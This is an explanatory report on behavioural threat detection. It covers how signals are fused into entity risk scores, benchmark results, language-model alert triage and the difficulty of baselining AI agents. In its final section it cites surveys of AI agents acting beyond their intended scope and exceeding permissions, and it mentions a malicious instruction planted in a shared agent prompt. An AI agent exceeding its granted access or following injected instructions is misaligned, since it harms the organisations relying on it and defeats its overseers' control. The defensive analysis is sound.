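An alert requires a risk of at least 0.7 and either contributions from two different signals or one signal with a weight of at least 0.5. After an entity triggers an alert, it cannot trigger another for six hours.

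Suppose a new program runs on the clerk's laptop and somebody signs in to her account from a country that is new for her. Both signals count towards her risk:

| Signal | s | f | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 0.8 | 20 | 0.8 / 3 = 0.27 |
| New country | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82 |

Her risk is 1 − (0.73 × 0.18), or 0.87, and the software raises an alert. If the sign-in comes six hours after the program, the program's signal has decayed to 0.13 and her risk is 0.84. The sign-in would have triggered an alert on its own, but the program would have left her risk far below the threshold.

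Weaker signals have to arrive close together to cause an alert. Three signals of weight 0.4 within a few minutes bring the risk to 0.78. At six-hour intervals, the same three bring it to only 0.56. Even an endless series at that interval would level off at 0.57, so an intruder who sets off one such signal every six hours would never cause an alert.

In Canale's test with 300 harmless installations a day, a new-program signal with a score of 0.9 would weigh only 0.03. The discount is also the same for every entity, so a rule that fires constantly for developers loses its weight for the backup service too, even if it has never fired there.

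Splunk, a security-software vendor, uses a more detailed discount in its entity risk score. It averages three multipliers, based on how often a detection fires for that entity, how often it fires across the whole environment, and how many of its past alerts were real. The first multiplier would keep some of the weight of an unusual signal on the backup service. The third depends on analysts recording their verdicts. Splunk then takes a weighted average of five figures, including the sum of the findings' scores, the highest score and the number of findings, but its description doesn't include the weights.

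### Testing the parts of the rule

Canale replaced the combination method while keeping the underlying rules and baselines the same. The averages below are from ten simulated periods:

| How signals combine | Attacks found, no limit on alerts | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR with a mild discount | 62% | 290 | 10% |
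| Highest single signal | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR, requiring independent detectors to agree | 58% | 78 | 18% |
| Noisy-OR with rarity weighting | 62% | 30 | 49% |

The sum, the mild noisy-OR and the rarity-weighted version found almost the same share of attacks when analysts could read everything, but they placed the attacks at different points in the queue. A sum can rank many weak signals above a few strong ones. For example, forty signals of weight 0.1 add up to 4, while two of weight 0.9 add up to 1.8.

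Canale calls the second method plain noisy-OR, but it also discounts frequent rules, using w = s/(1 + log(1 + f)). A signal scoring 0.9 from a rule that fires 200 times a day gets a weight of 0.14, assuming natural logarithms, compared with 0.04 under the stronger formula. Ten such signals from several rules would bring an entity's risk to 0.79 with the mild discount and 0.35 with the strong one. The increase from 10 to 49 per cent therefore measures the benefit of a much stronger discount. The test doesn't include a noisy-OR with no discount.

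The fourth method requires signals from independent detectors, to avoid double counting. The same sign-in may trigger two rules, one because the address is new and one because the country is new, and counting rules treats the second as corroboration of the first. This requirement removed nearly three quarters of the false alarms, but it improved the ranking much less than rarity weighting did.

A model that learned how to combine the signals did better still. Canale trained it on three simulated periods with labelled attacks and tested it on seven others. It found 59 per cent of attacks within the budget, compared with 45 per cent for rarity weighting. It did equally well when its training data left out the ten attack types that Canale wrote later. Few companies have enough labelled attacks to train such a model, so a formula with a few fixed numbers is easier to adopt.

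The half-life matters almost as much as the discount. When Canale lengthened it from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, and the share of attacks found within the budget fell from 56 to 33 per cent. A longer half-life lets harmless signals accumulate. If an entity produces a harmless signal of weight 0.1 every hour, its risk levels off at 0.18 with a half-life of one hour, at 0.50 with six hours, and at 0.80 with 24 hours, which is above the alert threshold.

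This result probably favours short half-lives more than a test on a real network would. Most of the simulated periods last 36 hours, which is too short to show whether a long half-life helps detect a theft that takes weeks. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks rather than a longer half-life. Vendors have chosen much longer half-lives. Splunk's *How behavioral analytics service calculates risk scores* describes an older product that multiplies an anomaly's score by 0.95 for each day of its age and drops it after seven days. At that rate a score would take about two weeks to halve.

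### Spreading risk to linked entities

An intruder who moves between systems may leave one weak signal on each. Canale connects these signals with a graph that links entities appearing in the same events, such as a person and a session, or a service and the data it reads. A signal adds its full weight to its own entity and 40 per cent of that weight to each neighbour.

Suppose somebody steals an IT engineer's password at the wholesaler, signs in to the backup server and restarts the backup service. The software records a signal of weight 0.6 on the engineer's account and one of 0.5 on both the server and the service. No entity reaches 0.7 from its own signal, but through the graph the engineer's account also receives 0.2 from the server and 0.2 from the service, which raises its risk to 1 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 0.74.

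Some entities, such as the wholesaler's mail server, have links to nearly everyone. If the server passed on risk, a strange program on one laptop would raise every employee's score. Canale therefore stops risk from passing through any entity with more than 150 neighbours. Only entities directly involved in a signal can raise an alert, so a person doesn't enter the queue merely because of what happened to their neighbours.

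The level of this cap matters more than the share of risk that neighbours receive. Shares of 20, 40 and 60 per cent gave similar results. In a version without rarity weighting, a cap of 50 neighbours reduced false alarms from 633 to 368 a day, but recall fell from 76 to 70 per cent. A lower cap blocks noise from shared services but also blocks some genuine trails.

To measure the value of the links alone, Canale kept the same signals but stopped risk from spreading between linked entities. The share of attacks found within ten false alarms a day fell from 81 to 62 per cent for attacks that left traces in two or more layers of the network, such as staff sign-ins and production servers. It fell only from 66 to 63 per cent for attacks confined to one layer. Spreading risk also makes more work for analysts, because one intrusion can raise alerts on several identities. With the complete system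 that Canale recommends, they had to open 4.3 case files for each attack found, compared with 2.2 when risk stayed with each entity.

### Elastic's entity risk score

Commercial scores are harder to examine because vendors often describe the inputs without the arithmetic. *Entity risk scoring*, a product guide from the security vendor Elastic, includes a worked example detailed enough to reconstruct the calculation. In it, a user has five open alerts with scores of 70, 45, 21, 21 and 21, which combine to give 36.16. The user's account is also marked as having "extreme impact", which raises the score to 53.11.

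The guide doesn't state the formula, but the following one reproduces the first figure. It sorts the alerts from highest to lowest and gives each less weight than the one before:

score = (a₁/1^1.5 + a₂/2^1.5 + a₃/3^1.5 + …) / 2.612

The five terms are 70, 15.9, 4.0, 2.6 and 1.9. They add up to 94.5, and dividing by 2.612 gives 36.16. The divisor is the total the weights would approach if the list of alerts were infinite, which is a value of the Riemann zeta function. *Identifying "At-Risk" Entities*, a developer's description of a host-risk feature for Elastic, lists that function among its methods, which supports the reconstruction.

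The formula handles noise well because alerts with a score of 21 can't raise an entity's total above 21, however many there are, while a single alert of 70 gives 26.8. But even one alert with the maximum score of 100 gives only 38.3, which Elastic labels "low". An entity would need about 60 such alerts to pass 90 and become "critical", unless its importance raised the score. Under Canale's rule, by contrast, one sufficiently strong and rare signal is enough for an alert.

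Elastic recalculates the score every hour from the past 30 days of alerts. By default it counts only alerts that analysts have not closed, and the documented steps do not reduce an alert's weight as it ages. A false alarm that nobody has closed can therefore raise an entity's score for a month.

### Who could do the most damage

The scores above measure how strange an entity's activity is. Analysts also need to know what an intruder could do with the entity's access. A strange sign-in to the finance director's account deserves attention before an equally strange one to a warehouse account that can be used only to view delivery times.

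In Elastic's example, the second step adds this context and raises the score from 36.16 to 53.11, which is consistent with doubling the odds. Read as a probability, 36.16 has odds of 0.3616 to 0.6384, or 0.57. Doubling gives 1.13, or a probability of 0.5311. Elastic weights "extreme" importance at 2, "high" at 1.5, "medium" at 1 and "low" at 0.5, and also gives privileged users a weight of 2. Working with odds keeps the result below 100 and leaves an entity with no open alerts at zero, however important it is.

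Microsoft Sentinel rates how unusual an activity is separately from how much damage a compromised account could cause. According to Microsoft, its Investigation Priority Score, from 0 to 10, reflects how improbable an activity is for a particular user, given the past behaviour of that user and their peers. The "blast radius" field rates the potential damage as low, medium or high, based on the user's place in the organisation's hierarchy and the account's roles and permissions. Other fields mark accounts that have local administrator rights, are less than 30 days old or have been unused for 180 days.

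Keeping deviation separate from access lets an analyst see whether an account is near the top of the queue because of what it did or because of what it can reach. In a combined score, a powerful administrator with trivial deviations may outrank an ordinary clerk with serious ones. The disadvantage of separating them is that somebody has to decide how to use the two fields together. Microsoft advises customers to use its anomaly scores to set priorities, not to alert on them directly. For alerts, it suggests requiring several true-or-false signals at once, such as a new country and a new internet provider. This is stricter than a noisy-OR, in which strong evidence on one signal can make up for a lack of it on another, and it would miss a thief who connects through a familiar provider.

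Sentinel also can't calculate blast radius for a user whose manager is missing from the company directory. The wholesaler's backup service has no manager, yet its key can read every table in the finance database. Elastic's importance levels don't depend on a hierarchy, so the wholesaler could mark the service as critical.

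## How well behavioural detection performs in tests

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the attacks in the data, including those that no detector found. Companies rarely have such a list for their own networks. Canale therefore tested detectors on a simulated company, then repeated some of the tests on public datasets.

### A simulated company

Canale modelled the company on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The simulated company has 200 people, including software engineers, researchers and business staff, who use 343 laptops and workstations. Its 23 services, such as mail, search and nightly backups, run on 166 machines at two sites. The simulator writes 35 kinds of log, covering staff devices and sign-ins, administrative work, job scheduling, the running services and their data, and performance monitoring.

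The 26 types of attack fall into three groups. Ten misuse a person's account, for example to get emergency access when there is no emergency. Eight involve non-human identities, such as a service that reads ten to thirty times its usual amount of data. In the other eight, a running program does something it has no reason to do, such as opening a command shell.

The ten 36-hour periods behind the main results contain 359 attacks after the warm-up. Canale checked that the simulator had not accidentally revealed these attacks. A simple model given only identifiers, such as session numbers, did no better than chance at picking out attack events. One given the contents of the log fields reached an AUC of 0.72.

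### Results within ten false alarms a day

Canale sorts each detector's alerts by score and counts the attacks found before false alarms exceed ten a day. Every detector therefore gets the same amount of analysts' time, and does well only if it scores real attacks above harmless but unusual activity. Comparing recall at each detector's own threshold would favour whichever detector alerts most often, because each threshold sets a different balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

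A limit of ten is strict for a large company. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of the use of language models in security work, cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and nearly 1,000 a day in the largest, though these figures include genuine alerts.

| Detector | False alarms a day at its own threshold | Attacks found at that threshold | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
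|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Sequence baselines | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Behavioural baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Isolation Forest | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion with tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Graph fusion with tuned rules | 19 | 71% | 71% |

On their own, the behavioural baselines found more than half of the attacks but also raised 317 false alarms a day. Many of their alerts have identical scores, probably because first-time events all look equally new. When Canale kept or dropped alerts with equal scores as a group, instead of taking them in time order, the 7 per cent fell to zero.

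Tuned rules have exceptions for each entity. During the warm-up, the software turns off any rule for an entity whose harmless activity triggers it, much as the wholesaler's staff would exempt the backup service from a midnight rule. Tuning raised the rules' detection rate within the budget from zero to 52 per cent. Compared with tuned rules, which represent rules that a security team has maintained properly, fusion gains 11 to 19 percentage points. Not all of that gain comes from baselines, because the fused systems also combine evidence differently.

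The results within ten false alarms a day slightly overstate performance, because Canale sets each detector's threshold using the same labelled attacks it uses to test the detector. A company has to choose its threshold in advance. In a stricter test, Canale set thresholds on three of the periods and applied them unchanged to the other seven. Graph fusion with tuned rules still found 71 per cent, but it averaged 10.9 false alarms a day and exceeded ten in three of the seven periods. Tuned rules alone found 43 per cent.

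The simulated company also has about 35 attacks a day, so most of the alerts its analysts read are about real attacks. If a real company had one attack a month and ran the best of these systems at ten false alarms a day, its analysts would check about 300 false alarms a month, and the system would have a 71 per cent chance of flagging the attack.

### People, services and running code

No detector was best for all three families. These figures have no limit on false alarms:

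| Detector | People | Non-human identities | Runtime code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 78% | 38% | 90% |
| Behavioural baselines | 57% | 38% | 67% |
| Sequence baselines | 81% | 56% | 41% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 58% | 54% | 71% |
| Graph fusion, without tuned rules | 76% | 58% | 87% |

Signatures work well on runtime code because a single request to the operating system can reveal the attack. Sequence baselines did best on people. They measure neither distance nor time, but they caught most cases of impossible travel and of regular contact with an outside machine because these attacks also put events in an unusual order.

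The low figure for baselines on non-human identities is surprising, since services are usually more regular than people, but much of the weakness came from a missing measurement. Three of the eight attack types in this family are bulk thefts that appear in only one log. The baselines did not yet measure volume in those logs, so they found none of these thefts. The attack types were about equally common, so the baselines must have found roughly 60 per cent of the attacks of the other five types, a slightly higher share than for people. Canale later added the missing measurement with the hourly volume baselines.

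Linking entities detected about 23 more of the 121 attacks that cross layers of the network, raising recall within the budget from 62 to 81 per cent. It detected about seven more of the 238 attacks confined to one layer.

Canale also tested attackers who try to keep each step inconspicuous, making three weak deviations on one entity a few hours apart. Signatures detected 25 per cent of these combinations, rarity-weighted fusion 70 per cent and baselines 87 per cent, though the baselines again raised hundreds of false alarms a day. This is the study's strongest evidence for collecting weak signals by entity, because rules that check one event at a time miss most of these attacks.

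### New attacks, larger companies and ordinary change

Canale wrote sixteen of the attack types first, finalised the rules and their exceptions, and then wrote the other ten. Graph fusion with tuned rules found 97 per cent of attacks in the first group and 30 per cent in the second. Tuned rules alone found 85 per cent and 22 per cent. A buyer who tests a product only on attacks its rules were written for would therefore greatly overestimate how well it detects other attacks.

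Close tuning to old attacks is probably not the only cause. The later group includes the three types of bulk theft that no baseline measured. It also includes impossible travel, regular contact with an outside machine and misuse of computing quotas, which the sequence baselines caught but the other detectors almost always missed. Graph fusion did not use the sequence baselines. If it missed all six of these types, it must have found about three quarters of the attacks in the other four. This is still a problem in practice, because a company can't know in advance what it will need to measure to detect the next attack.

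Detection can also get worse as a company grows. When Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten, false alarms from baselines rose from 318 to 2,700 a day. Rarity-weighted fusion produced 31 a day at the original size and 34 at the larger size, but attacks did not necessarily stay near the top of the queue. A related system sends severe runtime alerts straight to analysts and fuses the rest. With a budget of ten false alarms a day at both sizes, it found 62 per cent of attacks at the original size and 32 per cent at the larger size. The fixed budget represents a company that grows without hiring more analysts.

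Ordinary changes harmed performance less. A new service, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised daily false alarms from 317 to 393 for baselines and from 30 to 35 for rarity-weighted fusion. The share of attacks that fusion found within the budget fell from 49 to 44 per cent.

### Insider data and real sign-in logs

Canale ran the same detectors on two public datasets. The CERT insider-threat data, from Carnegie Mellon University, contain 17 months of sign-ins, file use, email and web browsing by about 1,000 invented employees, with 70 cases of insider misuse. The Los Alamos sign-in logs are real and contain 1.05 billion events over 58 days, including 169 red-team cases after a seven-day warm-up.

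| Detector | CERT: cases found | CERT: false alarms a day | CERT: found within ten a day | Los Alamos: cases found | Los Alamos: false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural baselines | 89% | 291 | 53% | 37% | 32,000 |
| Isolation Forest | 17% | 23 | 13% | 34% | 3,700 |
| Sequence baselines | 100% | 12,399 | 1% | 18% | 30,000 |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 30% | 0.9 | 30% | 0% | 3 |

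Two milder forms of fusion found 46 and 47 per cent of the CERT cases, with 1.5 and 5.4 false alarms a day. Canale interprets this as the same trade-off as in the simulated company, because fusion kept about half the recall of baselines with at most one fiftieth of the false alarms. Within the budget of ten false alarms a day, however, plain baselines found 37 of the 70 cases, graph fusion 33 and rarity-weighted fusion 21. The four-case difference between baselines and graph fusion could be chance, but the strong discount for frequent signals, which helped greatly in the simulated company, clearly did not help here.

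On the Los Alamos logs, none of the detectors in the table found any red-team cases when limited to ten false alarms a day, or even 100. Fusion raised a correct alert only after Canale added a signal from a neural network trained on which accounts normally connect to which computers. That one alert was on an account involved in 19 of the 169 cases, and came with 7.5 false alarms a day.

The attacks were hard to find because the red team mostly signed in to computers that the stolen accounts had not used before, and legitimate users also signed in to computers that were new to them millions of times. Rarity weighting therefore gave these sign-ins almost no weight. The data included only one kind of log and no tables linking accounts to people and devices, so the detector had no second signal to support the first.

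Ghantasala and colleagues had somewhat more success with the same logs, but on an easier sample. They kept every account the red team had used but only a tenth of the others, so about 8 per cent of the accounts in their test were compromised. Even so, 149 of the 160 alerts from their best detector were false.

### Why scores on CERT data can be so high

*User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) reports much better results on CERT, with a recall of 99.43 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5.71 per cent. The detector is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Each user's history contains up to nine sessions a day over 501 days, with 35 figures for each session, such as how often the user performed a certain action. The researchers trained the transformer to reproduce the histories of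 harmless users. A history that it reproduces badly is suspect, and an Isolation Forest sets the threshold for the error.

These rates count users, and the test set contained 210 harmless users and 174 insiders. In the data from which they came, insiders are much rarer. One of the three releases of CERT that the researchers used has 3,995 harmless users and five insiders. The table applies the published rates to that release:

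| | Published test set | The whole release |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless users | 210 | 3,995 |
| Insiders | 174 | 5 |
| Harmless users wrongly flagged | 12 | about 228 |
| Insiders found | 173 | 5 |
| Precision | 94% | about 2% |

The estimate may even be too favourable. On a small sample from that release alone, the same detector found all five insiders but wrongly flagged ten of 120 harmless users, or 8 per cent.

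The choice of test set also affects which model looks best. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin gave the same histories to an autoencoder, a simpler kind of network, which found 95 per cent of the insiders and wrongly flagged 1.4 per cent of the harmless users. The transformer found a larger share of the insiders, but across the whole release the autoencoder would raise about 57 false alarms, compared with 228 for the transformer. Seven of the twelve earlier models that the researchers list alongside their own have no false-positive rate, so they can't be compared in this way.

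A verdict on a user's full 17 months of activity also cannot show how early the detector would have raised an alert. An insider who copies files in March and resigns in April would count as found even if there wasn't enough evidence until May.

Results on CERT also call for caution because the data is synthetic. A program generated both the ordinary office work and the insiders' misuse, so a detector can score well by learning the program's patterns. The simulated employees are also more alike than real ones. The Gini coefficient of their activity is between 0.25 and 0.39 in Canale's measurements, compared with 0.70 for Los Alamos. Baselines raised 291 false alarms a day for about 1,000 CERT employees and 32,000 for roughly 11,000 Los Alamos accounts, about ten times as many per account. The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different kinds of log, but the higher rate for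 Los Alamos is what one would expect if real behaviour is less regular.

Elbasheer and Akinfaderin acknowledge that the data are synthetic and call for tests on real data. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), however, wrongly describes CERT as "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and uses it as evidence that a method works outside the researchers' own simulation. The test shows only that the method works on a second set of simulated data.

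Most of each record in CERT is empty, as in real logs. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) argues that detectors based on reconstruction error are poorly suited to such data, because a model can keep its average error low by reproducing the long inactive stretches while learning little about the short bursts of activity in which misuse occurs.

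### Tests on companies' own logs

Tests on operational logs are scarce and usually measure only part of the problem. Nandan and colleagues measured precision in their comparison on five organisations' cloud logs but could not count missed attacks. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, solved this by carrying out a simulated attack on the servers of a real business software company. In just under six days, 44 of the company's servers produced 15,060 rule-based alerts, 1,866 of them caused by the attack.

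The researchers tested whether simple properties of the alerts, without learned baselines, could put the real ones at the top, and repeated the test on seven datasets from artificial networks. The properties included the rule's severity, the number of alerts on the same machine, the variety of rules that fired there and the alert's rarity. They again measured performance by AUC.

| Ranking method | The company's servers | Average of all eight datasets |
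|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Rarity over a day | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variety of rules within an hour | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Weighted combination | 1.00 | 0.92 |

On the company's servers, alert severity did not help identify real alerts, while variety separated them from false ones almost perfectly. This supports waiting for different kinds of evidence about one entity. Rarity did worse than chance on average because some attacks set off the same rule thousands of times. Giving frequent alerts less weight would have hidden those attacks.

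These results depend partly on hindsight, because Uetz and colleagues by default score each alert using later alerts as well as earlier ones. When they used only earlier alerts, the combination's average fell to 0.75, little better than severity, although it stayed at 1.00 for the company. The company also faced only one attack, which was noisy and ended with ransomware. A thief who quietly uses a stolen key might not set off any rules.

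Figures from products in use cover more organisations but provide less information about missed attacks. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports a precision of 80.1 per cent for a Microsoft detector, based on 1,088 alerts that customers at 208 organisations chose to grade. Precision was lowest, at 72.9 per cent, for the first stage of an attack, when there is little evidence and an intruder's sign-in can look like an unusual but harmless one. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents' sessions at a company. Analysts judged 49 per cent of the sessions it sent them to be false alarms and 34 per cent to be real problems, most often exposed credentials. The remaining 17 per cent were correct detections of harmless activity, mainly the company's own security testing.

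### Language models as a filter

A language model can read alerts before analysts do and close those it considers harmless. Canale gave two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, every alert that rarity-weighted fusion raised over two simulated days. The models also received the events behind each alert and facts such as the person's role and usual hours. False alarms fell from 32.7 a day to about three. But Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that fusion had detected, and flash-lite did so for 17. Overall recall fell from 53 per cent to 37 per cent with Gemini 4 and 30 per cent with flash-lite.

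Canale then limited what the model could decide. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts, and the model could close any other alert only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. The model also received better alerts, produced by graph fusion with tuned rules. In three simulated periods this system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those detections depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and lost none of the 25. In three new periods it lost four of 23. The complete system found 17 per cent of attacks of the types written after tuning, because the model could not recover attacks that the earlier stages missed.

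After supervised training on labelled alerts, a smaller model again struggled with new attacks, wrongly closing 36 per cent of alerts about attack types left out of its training data. Canale then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, and this share rose to between 43 and 86 per cent across six runs. A second round of supervised training instead lowered the share to 13 per cent.

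*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports a better result for an AI agent that investigates security incidents. The agent wrongly dismissed 14 of 475 real alerts, or 3 per cent, and dismissed 73 per cent of the false ones. In Canale's first test, the models wrongly dismissed 36 to 53 per cent of the alerts that showed an attack and about 90 per cent of the false alarms. The agent may have missed fewer attacks partly because it was more cautious about dismissing alerts. Its alerts also concerned brute force, unauthorised access and misconfiguration, which may be easier to recognise than attacks spread across several systems.

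## Why normal behaviour is hard to define for an AI agent

In a survey that Abnormal AI published on 5 November 2026, 46 per cent of security professionals said their organisations could not establish and maintain baselines for AI agents, according to *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026). Pogorelec reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at this, so only about one in seven gave an answer in between.

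The split may partly reflect whether respondents' organisations have tried to build baselines for agents. Roughly half of the respondents said their organisations kept them, compared with 76 per cent for user sign-ins, so many of the 46 per cent may never have built one. The answers are also self-ratings, which don't show whether anyone's baseline has caught an attack. Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *AI Security* page advertises baselines for every user, application and agent.

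Respondents may also have had very different agents in mind, from those that do one narrow job thousands of times to those that attempt whatever an employee types.

### Tasks and permissions

A run is everything an agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final output. The wholesaler's invoice agent takes six or seven actions on most runs, but it took nineteen on the Polish invoice. On a day with 34 invoices, one of them like the Polish one, it performs about 230 actions. If ten were like that, it would perform about 350, even though the agent had not changed. The clerk's workload varies too, but she handles a difficult invoice with the same few applications, whereas the agent may choose a method it has never used before.

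When an agent works through delegation, its behaviour can vary with the permissions of the person who delegated the task. If a clerk and a finance director give an assistant the same request, it can open different records for each of them, and it may be refused access when working for the clerk but not for the director. Agents that employees build inside customer databases and project trackers often run on the employees' own credentials, according to *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026). In a survey covered by ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, 52 per cent of respondents said that agents at least occasionally inherit access meant for humans or other systems. A baseline that ignores who delegated the task therefore mixes several patterns of access.

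Agents that exist for only one job or are hard to trace in logs have no history in which to look for a pattern.

### How much repeated runs differ

An agent may act differently each time it runs, even with the same task and permissions. Its language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so an early choice can change the rest of the run.

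*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation with six models and 19 tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model.

Yagubyan compared the order of tools in each pair of runs:

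similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer run)

The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose the invoice agent reads an invoice, finds the order, looks up the supplier and prepares the payment. On a second run it also searches old correspondence. The runs differ by one insertion and the longer one has five steps, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

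A separate measure compares the arguments, which are the details the agent gives each tool. It divides the number of details two calls share by the number of distinct details across the two. If one search specifies a supplier and a year, and another specifies the same supplier and an order number, they share one of three details and score 0.33.

| Type of task | Similarity of tool order | Agreement of arguments | Different tool orders in ten runs |
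|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| Combining several tools | 0.90 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| Finding information | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Deliberately vague requests | 0.79 | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| All tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 | |

The agents mostly chose the same tools each time but varied the arguments they passed to them. A vague request, such as asking for help to prepare for tomorrow's meetings, made these arguments less consistent than the choice of model did. The final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, so a baseline of exact wording would be useless.

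Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found somewhat more variation in a different setting. Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Across 8,000 runs, they produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs.

These results probably understate how much a working agent's behaviour varies. Most of Yagubyan's tasks needed only a few tool calls, and real databases change between runs. However, the models in that test, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may vary less.

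A security team needs to monitor the arguments an agent passes to its tools as well as which tools it calls, but normal arguments are hard to define. Yagubyan found that variation in arguments did not predict failure, which suggests that most of it is harmless, such as a different date format. But when a fraudster diverts a payment, the only abnormal detail may be the account number, which is an argument. A baseline that ignores arguments would miss this fraud, but flagging every new argument would raise alerts constantly.

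### Changes to the agent itself

Changing the model can alter an agent's behaviour far more than random choice does. Mehta also ran agents on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, and the average length of a run differed about eightfold between models. If the wholesaler replaced one model with another, the number of actions per invoice could immediately rise or fall well outside its old range.

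The company may not know that the model has changed. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for managing agents at banks, warns that a provider can update the model on its own schedule. The company usually controls changes to the prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent) and to the list of tools, but different teams may make them without telling security staff.

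Memory can change an agent's behaviour gradually, with no single moment of change. If an invoice agent stores a note that a certain supplier always bills in euros, it may skip a search the next time, and after a year it may hold hundreds of such notes. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume a stable system. They argue that an agent that retains information is not the same system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. The same objection applies to a baseline, which also describes how the agent behaved in the past.

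### Narrow agents and general ones

Vendors tend to describe people as more predictable than AI agents. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam writes that employees habitually work regular hours and use familiar applications, whereas an agent may work at 3 am and contact dozens of services within seconds. Whitelaw concludes that a company should judge an agent against that agent's past behaviour and intended objective, not by human standards.

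Normal behaviour is arguably easier to define for a narrowly built agent than for a person, because the agent has no holidays, never changes jobs and has only the tools that its developer supplied. About 72 per cent of respondents to Abnormal AI's survey said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, although non-human identities include service accounts as well as agents. Yagubyan's results also support this view for clearly specified tasks, where the similarity of tool order averaged 0.89. However, Yagubyan did not test people, so the figure can't establish that such agents are more consistent than people.

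Both views can be right about different agents. An agent is likely to be most predictable when it has one job, a short list of tools, inputs in a standard format and an identity of its own. An agent that only copies invoice totals into a ledger would behave much like the backup service. Whitelaw's description fits coding agents and general assistants much better, because they take open-ended requests from employees and work with those employees' permissions.

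The invoice agent is somewhere in between, and some of its behaviour is more predictable than the rest. It should always run on the same server and use the same few tools, even when an invoice is unusual. The number of searches varies widely, and their wording is different nearly every time. A security team can therefore set tight limits for the stable features and loose ones for the rest, without deciding whether the agent as a whole is predictable.

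### Five references for normal

Before measuring a deviation, the team has to choose what to compare a run with. There are at least five candidates:

| Reference | Deviation it can reveal at the wholesaler | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | the invoice agent suddenly starts opening customer contracts | misuse that was there from the start, and slow change |
| Runs of the same type of task | a domestic invoice takes nineteen actions | harm within a usual sequence, and anything wrong on a type of task with few past runs |
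| Agents built from the same template | the agent for Polish suppliers sends email and the one for British suppliers never does | a fault in the template, which affects all of them |
| Successful runs | the agent skips the purchase order | a run that completes the task and does something harmful as well |
| A declared purpose | the agent tries to use a tool that is not on its list | misuse of a permitted tool, and needs that nobody wrote down |

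An agent's own history is the easiest baseline to obtain, but it may already contain unwanted behaviour. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65 per cent of enterprises had seen an agent act beyond its intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also says that agents often exceed their intended permissions during routine work.

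Comparing runs of the same type removes most of the variation that comes from the work itself. A day with ten foreign invoices no longer looks strange if the software compares each one with earlier foreign invoices. But this requires a reliable record of the task, which many logs lack. Separating runs by type also leaves less history for each comparison. If the agent processes two credit notes a month, the software has only 24 runs from the past year to compare with the next one.

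Pooling the histories of agents built from the same template, as Microsoft's blueprint identifiers allow, helps define normal behaviour for new and short-lived agents. But if somebody inserts a malicious instruction into the shared prompt, all the agents change together, so none stands out from the others.

Successful runs are a weak basis for defining an agent's normal behaviour, because success is a poor measure of security. An agent can pay the right supplier, completing its task, and then email the bank details to a stranger. Another can fail harmlessly by giving up on an unreadable scan. Success is still related to consistent behaviour. In Yagubyan's test, agents with a consistent tool order completed 90 per cent of runs correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the less consistent ones. Mehta found accuracy of 82 to 87 per cent on questions where an agent took at most two different paths,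 and 41 to 65 per cent where it took four or more. But *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that an agent can also fail in the same way every time.

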